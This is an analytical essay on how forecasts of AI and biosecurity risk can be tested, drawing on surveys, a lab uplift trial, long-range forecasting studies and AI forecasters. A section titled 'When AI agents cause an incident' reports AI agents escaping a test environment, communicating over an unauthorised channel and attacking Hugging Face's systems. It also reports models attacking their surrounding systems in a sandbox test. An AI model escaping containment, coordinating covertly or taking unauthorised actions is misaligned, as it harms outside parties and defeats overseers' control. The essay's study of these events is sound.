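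One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. Models probably also had another of the abilities by then, answering long questions about biological threats.

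The forecast of the ability took only months to check and was at least five years too late. The forecast of the risk is much harder to check. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Suppose one forecaster stays at 0.3% and another moves to 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the first by only 1.012 to 1, and the evidence would take about 91 such years to reach 3 to 1.

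Since o3 met the condition, these experts should, by their own forecast, now expect a risk of 1.5%. It isn't clear that experts in general reacted that way. When the institute surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters after August 2025 about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that when a model passes a test early, people may decide the test was less important than they had thought. If so, a conditional forecast is a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

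### A trial with real laboratory work

The second survey accompanied an experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

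The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It was 5.2% with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6% without it (5 of 76), a difference well within the range of chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare this with what people had forecast:

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
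|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. If that had been the true success rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast of 12% success without AI is harder to reject, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, though there were only 17 virologists. This may be because they no longer remember how hard these tasks are for a beginner.

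However, the trial doesn't refute the belief that AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had also expected too much of beginners. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so they recruited too few people to learn much from rates near 6%. With a success rate that low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

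Other results point to a small benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. After the trial, the researchers chose a model that combined all the tasks and used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

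AI matched top virologists on a written test, yet it gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. Both findings can be right because the two studies measured different things. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the information a specialist would need. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often suggested incorrect materials. Some laboratory work is also easier to show than to describe, and participants in both groups of the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more didn't do better, so the weak result wasn't simply due to some of them ignoring it.

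Neither study measures the chance of an attack. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. These conditions would make it overestimate what beginners could achieve. But it also gave them only eight weeks and excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant experience, who might have used AI better.

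The result makes it harder to interpret the grade for the 2025 question about weapons, which resolved Yes partly because OpenAI decided that its models might meaningfully help novices. A forecaster who answered 10% because they expected AI not to help novices much lost points, but the only large trial from that year found no significant benefit on its main measure. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, which came out months after the trial ended, did meet OpenAI's standard. The trial can't confirm or refute that, since none of its participants used GPT-5.2.

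Trials of fast-moving technology are often out of date by the time they are published. Participants in this one finished on 22 August 2025, the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, and by then the companies had released stronger models. A repeat would give a more current result, but it might not show whether the forecasts were right. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is a difference of about three people, so it would be hard to tell from another trial of the same size which figure was closer. A large increase would be easy to see. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, forecasters said they would raise their estimates of the outbreak risk in 2028, to a median of 0.7%.

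They changed their estimates of the outbreak risk only slightly after learning the actual result. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop seems about right for one small trial of a single step towards an attack.

### When AI agents cause an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor that separates AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, from AI incidents, which have already caused it. The monitor's entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's December warning as a hazard. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which is an incident by the OECD's definition.

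It took a while for outsiders to learn what had happened. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and METR's investigation supply the dates for Hugging Face, and the Press Trust of India reported those for the September training run that led OpenAI to pause its most capable models:

| Incident | What came to light | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | 16 July | 3 days |
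| | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 7 days |
| | METR published how many agents took part | 26 August | 44 days |
| Model reached the internet during training, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI described the event | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). These numbers would settle a forecast about whether a large group of AI agents could cooperate in an attack, but took six weeks to appear.

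Such delays matter for questions with a fixed deadline. Suppose a question asks whether, by 15 July 2026, AI agents will break into an outside company's systems without being told to. The correct answer is Yes, because the attack ended on 13 July. On the deadline, however, the public knew of no attack, and a day later people knew of an attack but not that AI agents were behind it. An administrator who resolves the question immediately will get it wrong. A question writer can prevent this by requiring only that the event happen before the deadline and allowing a few more months for evidence to appear.

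The July attack settles fewer of the earlier forecasts than one might expect. OpenAI's December warning was right that models would soon be able to carry out serious attacks, but it discussed people misusing the models, and the July attack involved no malicious user. The warning therefore predicted the ability but said little about how the harm came about. By September, OpenAI was planning for both attackers who use its models and models that take unauthorised actions by themselves.

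Forecasts of catastrophe remain unresolved, and nothing reported about the July attack comes close to the MIT survey's threshold for one. But a smaller incident can change a forecaster's estimate of the probability of a larger one. In the earlier hypothetical four-step example, the forecaster gave a 40% chance that somebody would deploy a dangerous AI without dependable controls. Raising this to 60% after the attack would increase the final risk from 2.4% to 3.6%. How much to raise the 40% estimate is a matter of judgment, because the agents escaped from a test and not from a product on sale.

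Counts of incidents also depend on which incidents become public. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, so the public would probably have heard about the breach even if OpenAI had stayed silent. When a model misbehaves inside a company's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it. If forecasters predict five incidents in a year and the public hears of two, the forecasters may have been too pessimistic, or companies may not have disclosed the other three. If reports rise the following year, the cause could likewise be more harm or companies disclosing more of it.

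### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a warning leads people to act, the harm may never happen. OpenAI says in its 2025 post on biology that it isn't acceptable to wait and see whether an attack occurs before choosing safeguards. The company is right to act early, but if the safeguards prevent an attack, the clearest evidence that the warning was justified will be missing.

In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If governments and companies adopted both precautions and no epidemic followed, the outcome would be consistent with both the experts' forecasts and the view that there had never been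 much danger.

A year without an attack is only weak evidence against a forecaster who warned of one. In an invented example, one person gives a 10% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year without new safeguards and 2% with them, while a sceptic gives 1% either way. If the safeguards are introduced and no attack happens, the result favours the sceptic by about 1.01 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first person gave it 98%. Without the safeguards, a year with no attack would favour the sceptic by 1.1 to 1, which is roughly ten times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale but still weak.

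People who warn of a risk could excuse a wrong forecast by crediting safeguards whenever nothing happens. The biorisk study avoids much of this problem because its researchers specified two precautions and its experts estimated the risk in advance, both with and without them. If governments adopt only one precaution, or adopt both badly, graders can see that the 0.4% estimate, which assumed both, doesn't apply.

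Researchers can also test what happens without precautions, provided they do so in a safe setting. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models without safety filters. Had the filters been on, a low success rate could have meant either that AI was little help or that the filters had worked. OpenAI ran a similar test after the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. This supports OpenAI's warning about what could happen without better training, and the check took weeks instead of years. The evidence is limited because a model might behave differently in a simulation and because OpenAI both designed the test and reported the result.

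OpenAI also says that retrospective tests suggest the safeguards it used for publicly released models would have prevented the July attack, although nobody can repeat the original events to confirm this. If OpenAI is right, the attack is stronger evidence about how companies run their internal tests than about the risk from released products.

Precautions also have drawbacks, so people want to know whether they were necessary. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards when it decided to pause. If one company pauses and another doesn't, the second company's experience can help check the first company's warning. The warning would look well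 founded if the second company's models then caused the harm it described, and weaker if they caused none for several years. The comparison is rough because companies also differ in their models, customers and security.

A limit shared by all laboratories would prevent even that comparison. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants laboratories to agree on a limit that no model may pass until developers can monitor their models better. He proposes perplexity as one measure; its logarithm is the loss used in scaling laws. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

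OpenAI could check part of that forecast as soon as a model reached the range, much as it checked its prediction of GPT-4's loss. But "new abilities" could describe almost any improvement, and outsiders don't have the code sample. If laboratories agreed to a limit that kept their models from reaching 0.70, the forecast would stay untested while the agreement lasted.

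## How long-range forecasts can be tested before their date

Most forecasts about 2100 are hard to test simply because the date is so far away, though an agreed limit on AI development could also leave a forecast untested for years. In April and May 2023, two groups of 11 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent eight weeks examining each other's reasons. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives their final median forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptical group.

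Suppose the risk is the same every year. A forecaster who gives probability P to a catastrophe within T years then gives this probability to the first t years passing without one:

chance of t quiet years = (1 − P)^(t ÷ T)

The forecasts cover the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Under the formula, the chance of seven years without a catastrophe is 0.8^(7 ÷ 77), or 98.0%, for the concerned group and 0.9988^(7 ÷ 77), or 99.99%, for the sceptics. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.02, so seven years without a catastrophe shift the odds towards the sceptics by only 2%.

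| No catastrophe by | Concerned group gave this | Sceptics gave this | Odds in favour of the sceptics | Trust in the sceptics, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 98.0% | 99.99% | 1.02 to 1 | 50.5% |
| 2050 | 92.5% | 99.96% | 1.08 to 1 | 51.9% |
| 2100 | 80.0% | 99.88% | 1.25 to 1 | 55.5% |

Even if no catastrophe happened by 2100, an observer would still be close to undecided. Part of the question would also remain open then, because the institute counted a collapse as existential if, for example, the population stayed below one million for at least a million years.

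The gap between the groups' forecasts also narrows as time passes, even if neither group learns much. If the concerned group kept its yearly risk unchanged, its forecast for 2100 would fall from 20% to 18.4% by 2030 because fewer years would remain. Someone comparing the two groups' forecasts in 2030 could mistake the narrower gap for agreement.

Testing a method of long-range forecasting by waiting for outcomes is as slow as testing a single forecast that way. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that each well-designed experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that arrives sooner.

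### Questions that settle by 2030

The two groups' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change the participants' forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

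An invented example shows how a crux can bring two people closer. The question is whether a laboratory will demonstrate some dangerous AI ability by 2030:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Yes | 50% | 20% | |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Risk after a Yes | 24% | 3% | 21 points |
| Risk after a No | 16% | 0.5% | 15.5 points |

A Yes would raise both forecasts and widen the gap, while a No would narrow it. An observer who puts the chance of a Yes at 35%, halfway between the two forecasters' estimates, expects a gap of 17.4 points afterwards, about 8% smaller than the current one. If both forecasters gave a Yes the same chance, the average gap wouldn't change, because each person's current forecast is the average of what they would say after a Yes and after a No. A question is therefore useful as a crux only if the two sides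 disagree about how likely a Yes is.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of the median pair of sceptical and concerned participants by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

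Some questions could change one person's forecast much more than they could change the gap between the groups. The institute describes a participant whose 25% forecast would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power, so an answer that changed one group's forecasts often didn't change the other's.

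Progress in many AI abilities was a weak crux between sceptics and concerned participants because both groups already expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. A new benchmark record can therefore settle a capability forecast without changing either group's view of the risk.

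The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in human wellbeing, the median forecast was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, and questions ending in 2030 cannot fully settle it.

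Eight weeks of debate also had little effect on the forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI after GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful now that AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, because the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

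### Trusting whoever did best on short questions

If people who forecast the next three years well also agreed about 2100, their view would deserve extra weight. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, answered questions about both periods, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare their accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

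This leaves open whether accurate forecasters really hold no distinctive view. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and a poor measure hides real correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill rather than luck. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.30 would be observed as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant among 169 people. The result is evidence against a strong link, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

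The next set of questions will resolve in 2030 and provide more evidence. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even someone who correctly predicted AGI by 2030 may not know whether it will be dangerous.

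### Forecasts that waited 25 years

At least one group of researchers has waited decades to grade long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, asked people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last period ended in 2022.

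Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. The researchers picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also promised anonymity and asked for quick judgments, at roughly one country per minute.

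They compared the answers with two simple formulas. One predicted no change, and the other gave every country the frequency with which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores:

| Subject and period | No change | Later frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
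| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists were also wrong less often when they put a chance above 50% (23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists). Specialists in borders had no such advantage over other people.

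The forecasters' advantage over the formulas shrank as they predicted further ahead. The proliferation specialists' error was about a third of the second formula's at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the formula's at 10 years and almost nine-tenths at 25.

The nuclear result depends on very few events. The five positive outcomes at 25 years came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were counted once for each year of the survey and India only for 1988. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a calm period. AI abilities change fast, so the study is better evidence that people can foresee slow developments than AI developments.

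For forecasts of catastrophe, the most relevant part is what the 1997 participants predicted about nuclear war:

| Nuclear weapons used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better at 10 and 25 years, but so would anyone who gave a lower probability, because no war occurred. By the quiet-years calculation, 25 years of peace favour 11% over 18% by less than 1.1 to 1. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Their forecasts for periods that have not yet ended are almost the same as other people's, so even their good record on proliferation gives no reason to prefer a higher or lower probability for 2097.

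### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, which XPT used for some of its prizes, can score forecasts before the outcome is known. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. If the other team's median for a catastrophe is 2%, a forecaster who said 3% is off by one percentage point and one who said 10% is off by eight, so the second earns a sixty-fourth as much.

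In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why this might reward honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They would win if they all wrote 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure, their best choice is to do it too.

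To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 members of the public in early June 2021 to predict ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and those in the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. Those in the third could win it only in a lottery.

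On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges instead of their middle estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than rewarding accuracy.

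The method can make people try about as hard as a real outcome would, at least for forecasts a few weeks ahead. Participants in this experiment had good reason to expect the panel's answers to be close to the truth because superforecasters have long records on short-range questions, but no panel has a record on events 75 years away.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways forecasters could exploit the system. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous. A forecaster might also leave out evidence that the other team is unlikely to know. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

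The harder problem for AI risk is that the method assumes careful people reach the same answer. The concerned and sceptical groups in 2023 worked for weeks and ended at 20% and 0.12% respectively. A concerned forecaster asked to predict a sceptical panel's answer would score best by answering about 0.12%, whatever they believed. The score would then measure how well the forecaster understood the sceptics, and the choice of panel would largely determine which view of the risk looked accurate.

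*Improving judgments of existential risk* makes a more modest case for such methods, arguing that better judgments would be very valuable even if the gains were small and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A forecaster's answers can contradict each other, and a grader can find the contradiction without knowing what will happen. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then and a 2% chance if it doesn't. These imply a total risk of 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or 13.2%. If the same person puts the total at 5%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. A grader can also check that the forecaster's chance of an event by 2100 is no lower than their chance of the same event by 2050.

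People often make mistakes when estimating probabilities over long periods. A 1% chance each year gives a 63.4% chance over a century, because 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634. Someone who adds the yearly chances gets 100%, and someone who assumes the risk is the same for any length of time gets 1%.

Tetlock's team used this calculation to check the forecasts in the 25-year study. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance within five years and the risk stays constant, the chance should be 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25. A forecaster who instead said 50% for 10 years and 80% for 25 would be off by about 13 points on average. The actual forecasts were off by 8 points on average. The proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate on nuclear weapons, came closest to the formula.

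That is some evidence that consistent forecasters are better, but it comes from one small group. Answers that depart from the formula aren't always wrong, because the yearly risk may rise or fall over time. For example, someone who expects no dangerous AI before 2035 and a great deal of danger afterwards should give answers that don't fit a constant yearly risk.

Passing such checks proves little about the risk itself, since forecasts of 20% and 0.12% can both be consistent. The checks are most useful for finding forecasts that need more thought, and they give results within minutes.

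### Models that know only the past

Researchers can train a language model only on text written before a certain date, ask it about later events, and check its answers at once. They can't do this with people, who already know recent history. Evans suggests in *Vintage Large Language Models* training a model on text up to 2019 and testing how well it forecasts the years to 2024, including the course of the pandemic as the first evidence of it comes in. A model trained on text up to 1989 could be tested on 35-year forecasts.

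The largest such model, according to its developers, is Talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked about 2026, described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. Ocean liners were already faster than that in 1930, so the answer probably reflects older books in the training data more than any trend of the time. When asked about a second world war, Talkie answered that none was coming, then added that a spark might set Europe alight at any moment. That answer is hard to score because it doesn't include a probability.

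The developers also measured how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The improbability rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the cutoff mostly worked. But the measure is a crude test of foresight, because a new word such as "transistor" makes a description improbable even if the event was easy to foresee.

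Despite a filter, some later knowledge still got into Talkie, including information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. This can happen when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960, or when a library has recorded the wrong date. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers during the last stage of training, which they acknowledge may have added more.

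More recent cutoffs make it easier to find enough text. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, built a series of models with a new cutoff every month from 2013 to 2024. The models' performance approaches that of ordinary models of similar size, although a gap remains on several tasks. A researcher could put the same ten-year question to each model in turn and see how soon they began to rate the right answer as likely. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues tested the models on choosing investments.

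These models have at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Talkie has 13 billion. They are all far weaker than the best current systems, so a bad forecast from one of them may reflect a weak model rather than an unpredictable event. Evans estimates that training a state-of-the-art model costs more than $200 million. Such a model might also need 50 trillion words, far more than survive from most earlier periods. He suggests using AI to write variations on old documents, which adds text but no new facts about the period.

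Telling an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date would take much less work. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models can do this. In its example, the instructions forbid any knowledge from after May 2002, give US growth, inflation and interest rates for May 2005, and ask for the interest rate a year later. The researchers then repeat the request with the same figures but a date far beyond the model's release. A model that ignored later knowledge would give the same spread of answers both times.

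None of the models Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed. One model forecast a rate of 5% and explained this with the central bank's habits in the 1990s, but such an explanation doesn't show whether the model worked out the number or remembered it. Good results from ordinary models on past events are therefore weak evidence that they can forecast the future, at least in economics, the field tested. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might seem better at forecasting than it is, because it has read far more about 2005 than it will have read about next month.

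### What AI forecasters can add

On questions that settle within months, AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. On 5 September 2026, two months after the announcement of probable parity on ForecastBench, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and the contest looks only four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge on questions that take years to settle, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test.

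AI forecasts are cheap enough that they could make some of the other methods more practical. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If a risk depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 possible combinations. At $3 each, an AI could forecast them all for about $3,000, while hiring superforecasters to do the same would cost more than $10 million.

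It is uncertain whether the AI's answers would be good. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts the blog consulted in 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually.

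Forecasting what a policy would *cause* is harder again. Suppose that strict AI laws reduce the risk of catastrophe in every situation, but governments mostly pass them after a serious accident:

| Situation | Chance of it | Chance that laws pass | Risk with laws | Risk without laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 30% | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| No serious accident | 70% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

In this invented example, the overall risk is 4.9% if laws pass and 2.7% if they don't. A correct conditional forecast would make the laws look harmful, because they mostly pass when the world is already in danger. If an AI forecasts each situation separately, its forecasts show the benefit of the laws, but only if someone thought to include accidents among the conditions.

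Nobody can rerun history to check a forecast of what a decision would cause, so the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test AI systems' causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with the AI's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the results should give at least a first idea of how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

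AI forecasting systems underestimate AI progress, and the institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't correct this, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Human forecasters also underestimate AI progress, which weakens any test that relies on agreement between them and AI systems. If the systems learned from the same articles that human forecasters read, both may give low estimates of AI risk because of the same mistake.
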